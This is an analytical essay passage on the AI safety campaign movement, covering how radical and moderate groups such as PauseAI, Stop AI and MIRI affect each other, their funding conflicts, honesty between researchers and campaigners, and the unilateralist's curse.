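The groups' aims overlap so much that tactics are often the clearest difference. Morgan (2026) recounts in *Inside the AI resistance* that two of Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, later spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

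Groups that disagree about tactics still appear together. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a march of about 300 people past AI companies' London offices in February 2026, organised jointly by PauseAI and Pull the Plug. By the autumn, Pull the Plug's members were interrupting industry events. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, PauseAI's head, Maxime Fournes, called such direct action "extremely counterproductive" and warned that AI companies would use it to turn the public against the whole movement. Anyone who had seen the two groups march together might wonder how separate they were.

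A harsher test came in April, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Anyone can post on a public server, so the messages are weak evidence about PauseAI, but they made it easy for opponents to link the group to the attack. Yet five months later Altman promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. He evidently distinguished evaluators from his attacker, but legislators and voters know the field less well and may not.

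MIRI doesn't fit neatly on either side of the division. It spent most of its history on technical alignment research, but its president, Nate Soares, now briefs members of Congress. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Soares's account of a meeting with one representative, during which about six others joined and asked how much time was left. Soares doesn't need access to any company's offices to do this work, but his technical background is part of the reason politicians listen.

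### What radicals do to moderates

Radicals can help moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either moderate or radical aims and, varied separately, either moderate or radical tactics. The second group was moderate, and its description was the same for every participant.

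In the radical version of the first experiment, on animal rights, one group's activists blocked traffic and poured animal blood on delivery trucks, and some advocated violence. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 after people read about these tactics and 5.01 after they read about peaceful ones. In the radical version of the second experiment, climate activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group, measured on a longer scale, was 73.15 after people read about the radical tactics and 69.31 after they read about peaceful ones. Both gains were about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small compared with how much people differed. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained.

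Radical aims had much less effect. A group that wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year did not significantly change support for the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims made people identify slightly more with the moderates, but this did not happen in the climate experiment. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI combine radical aims with lawful tactics, so these results suggest they would do little to make safety researchers look moderate. Stop AI's tactics are closer to the ones that produced the effect, though much milder than throwing stones. Groups with radical aims may still help in ways the experiments did not measure, for example by getting legislators to discuss a halt at all.

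Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may have made a helpful effect more likely. Participants read about the moderates straight after the radicals, which sharpens the contrast, and nobody tried to persuade them that the two groups were the same, as companies fighting a law would.

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from a British climate campaign. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic for a week by climbing onto gantries above the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) used surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends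 of the Earth.

The protests probably caused only part of that rise, because a UN climate summit took place at the same time and there was no comparison group. Social Change Lab, the research group that ran the surveys, published enough figures for a rough estimate of the protests' share. Awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on average, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. That gives about 0.02 points, a third of the total rise of 0.06. By this estimate, the protests increased public support for Friends of the Earth by less than one percentage point. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies; the estimate was slightly negative but not statistically significant. A group like Friends of the Earth can therefore become more popular without its policies gaining support.

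Other studies point in several directions:

- In six experiments that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause.
- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran experiments with 485 and 455 people. Radicals raised support for moderates in the first, but in the second they only lowered support for themselves.
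- Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests may cause a short-term backlash, but cites other work suggesting that it doesn't last.
- Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, showed people in Britain a random selection of real news articles about disruptive protests. The results are preliminary.

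Nobody seems to have tested the effect on AI campaigns, and there are good reasons not to assume it would be the same. One researcher quoted in Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) suggests that people can dislike climate protesters without turning against the cause because the cause is so familiar. AI campaigns are newer, so the protesters may be all that some people know of them. They are also much smaller, and people can't compare moderates with radicals they have never heard of. Over 92% of British adults surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas Pull the Plug has about 300 members. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds of people at a PauseAI march in November.

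AI campaigners start with a sympathetic public. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. But the studies of protest measured public opinion, while safety researchers who work with AI companies need the goodwill of executives and officials. The evidence is a reason not to panic about radicals, but it doesn't justify encouraging them in the hope that companies will reward moderates.

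### Money that AI companies can't withdraw

A campaign group that depends on an AI company's money can't attack that company without risking its funding. The Future of Life Institute is in one of the strongest positions to criticise AI companies, because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. But the institute had also received $10 million in 2015 from Elon Musk, who now runs a leading AI company. OpenAI was looking for links of this kind when it subpoenaed critics in 2025.

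Much of the other money for AI safety is tied to the AI industry. Tallinn, who has supported MIRI through his Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also took part. Donors with such investments can still call for restraint, as Tallinn did when he signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause. However, if they fund a campaign to halt Anthropic's research, they risk part of the wealth that pays for it.

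The next large source of money will probably be AI company staff. In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht predicted that share sales would soon make many employees who cared about safety very rich, and Anthropic listed its shares four months later. He welcomed the prospect but worried that a handful of like-minded advocacy groups in Washington would receive most of the money. He thought spending that was too narrow and too visible could provoke opponents and make politicians avoid the subject.

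Employees' money also creates a conflict of interest. Suppose an employee holds $10 million in shares and gives a tenth to a campaign. If the campaign succeeds and the share price halves, her remaining shares lose $4.5 million in value. She could reduce this conflict by selling her shares first. The campaign could protect itself by asking for several years' money in advance, so that she couldn't stop paying when it criticised her employer.

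Secrecy makes such conflicts impossible to judge. Pull the Plug's organisers told reporters that their backer works in the AI industry but did not name the person. Irreplaceable, the group that wants to halt all work on the most advanced models, doesn't list its donors either. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that one of Irreplaceable's strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, and that a sceptic called the campaign astroturfing, or fake grassroots activism. Protos is openly hostile, and sharing an employee with the center doesn't show who funds Irreplaceable. But Irreplaceable could answer the charge by naming its donors.

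Safety research seems to have much more money than campaigning. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers up to $20 million to a new organisation, and more in exceptional cases, whereas Irreplaceable has said its budget is at least a million. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that campaign groups may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given how urgent their work is. Gates has a stake in this claim, having founded one such group. Most of the groups in the article also wrote their own descriptions, which nobody checked. Still, Alexander agrees there is a gap in one area, because some partisan organisations and candidates can't take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors.

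Small donors make a group independent, but their money builds up slowly. After Coxon's warning in September, 681 people volunteered for PauseAI in a week. If each gave $20 a month, they would raise about $163,000 a year, enough to employ one and a half organisers at the $2,000 a week that Irreplaceable pays.

In China, the division of labour may not be possible. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* finds that independent safety work there has almost no funding. The country has hundreds of billionaires, but its Charity Law requires charities to work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A group that depended on charitable donations could hardly press the government to slow the country's AI companies.

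### Accurate information and no deception

Campaigners need to know what companies are building, or they will ask for laws that don't cover it. Staff often can't tell them. Mowshowitz writes that current employees rarely give public interviews about the danger because their colleagues frown on it or their employer won't allow it, and he singles out Anthropic for refusing permission. In November, 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) described a month of "dubious firings" and new clauses that stop staff from speaking, in a summary that named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together.

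Leaks could fill the gap, but they break promises and may help rivals catch up. Campaigners would do better to get information through channels the companies have accepted or the law protects. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, counts it as a real gain that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit independent evaluators. Evaluators who publish their findings, even with trade secrets removed, give campaigners and companies the same information at the same time. California's SB 53 also protects some employees who report serious dangers.

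Insiders need accurate information in return, especially about politics. In figures that Mowshowitz quotes from the pollster David Shor, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, even after a sharp rise. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* also says that people are worried but don't yet treat AI as a top priority. A researcher who reads that most Americans want slower AI may therefore be wrong to expect Congress to act soon. Leicht and Singer warn that the science of verification is still young, so campaigners can't promise that a particular limit would be checkable.

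Each side will also be tempted to deceive. A researcher could win a company's trust by calling campaigners hysterical while privately agreeing with them. Campaigners could demand a permanent ban they don't want so that a pause looks moderate. If either came out, people would have reason to distrust both groups. They can avoid this by being open about where they disagree on tactics and which fears they share. An evaluator shouldn't help plan a protest against the company it inspects, because the company could then fairly doubt its reports.

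A reviewer of Grace's essay, who had read a draft with some hesitation, has a related complaint. The reviewer thought most of the essay's arguments were good and that it had probably been very influential, but found that people who then took up slowdown work often relied more on rhetoric than on sound reasoning. The arguments that caught on were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional relationships. In the reviewer's opinion, anyone who accepted those as grounds for stopping AI would have to oppose a large share of technological progress, which has been the main source of human success. The reviewer thought alliances with people who hold these views were probably still a good idea, but found it hard to be in one without absorbing their beliefs.

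Such alliances are now common. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI beside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. When PauseAI's British director handed out leaflets in London, people talked to him about sloppy office work and pupils losing the ability to think. Someone campaigning to prevent human extinction could easily start repeating whatever gets the best response.

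The reviewer is right about the danger, but too quick to dismiss the other arguments. An actor who wants control over copies of her voice isn't committed to opposing vaccines or railways. Grace answers the charge of Luddism in a similar way, arguing that someone who thinks advanced AI will probably destroy the world is no more against technology than someone who refuses radioactive toothpaste. At the February march, Fournes told the crowd that they did not agree on everything, named their different concerns and asked only for the slowdown they all wanted. A campaigner who follows his example can march with people worried about jobs without claiming to share their reasons.

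### The unilateralist's curse

Even honest and well-funded campaigners can do harm if each acts alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people share a goal, and any one of them can take a step that affects them all. Each judges honestly, but with some error, whether the step would help. The step happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, so in effect the person who most overestimates its benefit decides for the group.

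If ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly taking a harmful step, and they err independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Campaign groups read the same forums and share some staff, so their mistakes probably overlap, which would make the chance lower. If they always made the same mistakes, it would be 10%.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. The groups can share their reasons before anyone acts. A group that is alone in favour can ask what the others may have noticed, or it can accept a collective decision. Even a fairly weak rule, under which a group acts only if at least two of the other nine agree, would cut the chance of a harmful step from 65% to 7%. The rule would block few helpful steps if groups are reasonably good at recognising them. If each group recognises a helpful step 60% of the time, at least three of the ten will do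 so 99% of the time. Requiring a majority of six would let only 63% of helpful steps go ahead.

Campaigners need this much caution for steps that are hard to undo and that commit everyone else, such as publishing a company's secrets, tying the cause to one political party or backing a bill that exempts careless developers. Violence is the clearest example, since a single attacker can discredit people who never met him. Someone acting alone is also the least likely to consult others first. Leaflets and small lawful marches need less caution because a mistake there does little damage.

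MIRI will hold its planned march on Washington only if 100,000 people sign up. The condition mainly guards against a poor turnout, and reaching it wouldn't prove that the march is a good idea, but it does prevent one organisation's enthusiasm from deciding the matter. Other groups find it harder to decide together. Alexander, who sides with PauseAI Global, reports that it and PauseAI US have split acrimoniously. There is no body that both would defer to.

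Too much deference between groups can block good proposals. If ten groups must all approve a joint bill, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a good bill fails about 65% of the time. Campaigners would do better to reserve vetoes for dangerous steps and let any group try the rest.

The same arithmetic applies to AI companies. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a catastrophic model to be safe, the chance that at least one builds it is also about 65%. A company that asks campaigners to wait for wider agreement before acting should accept at least as strict a rule for its own next model.
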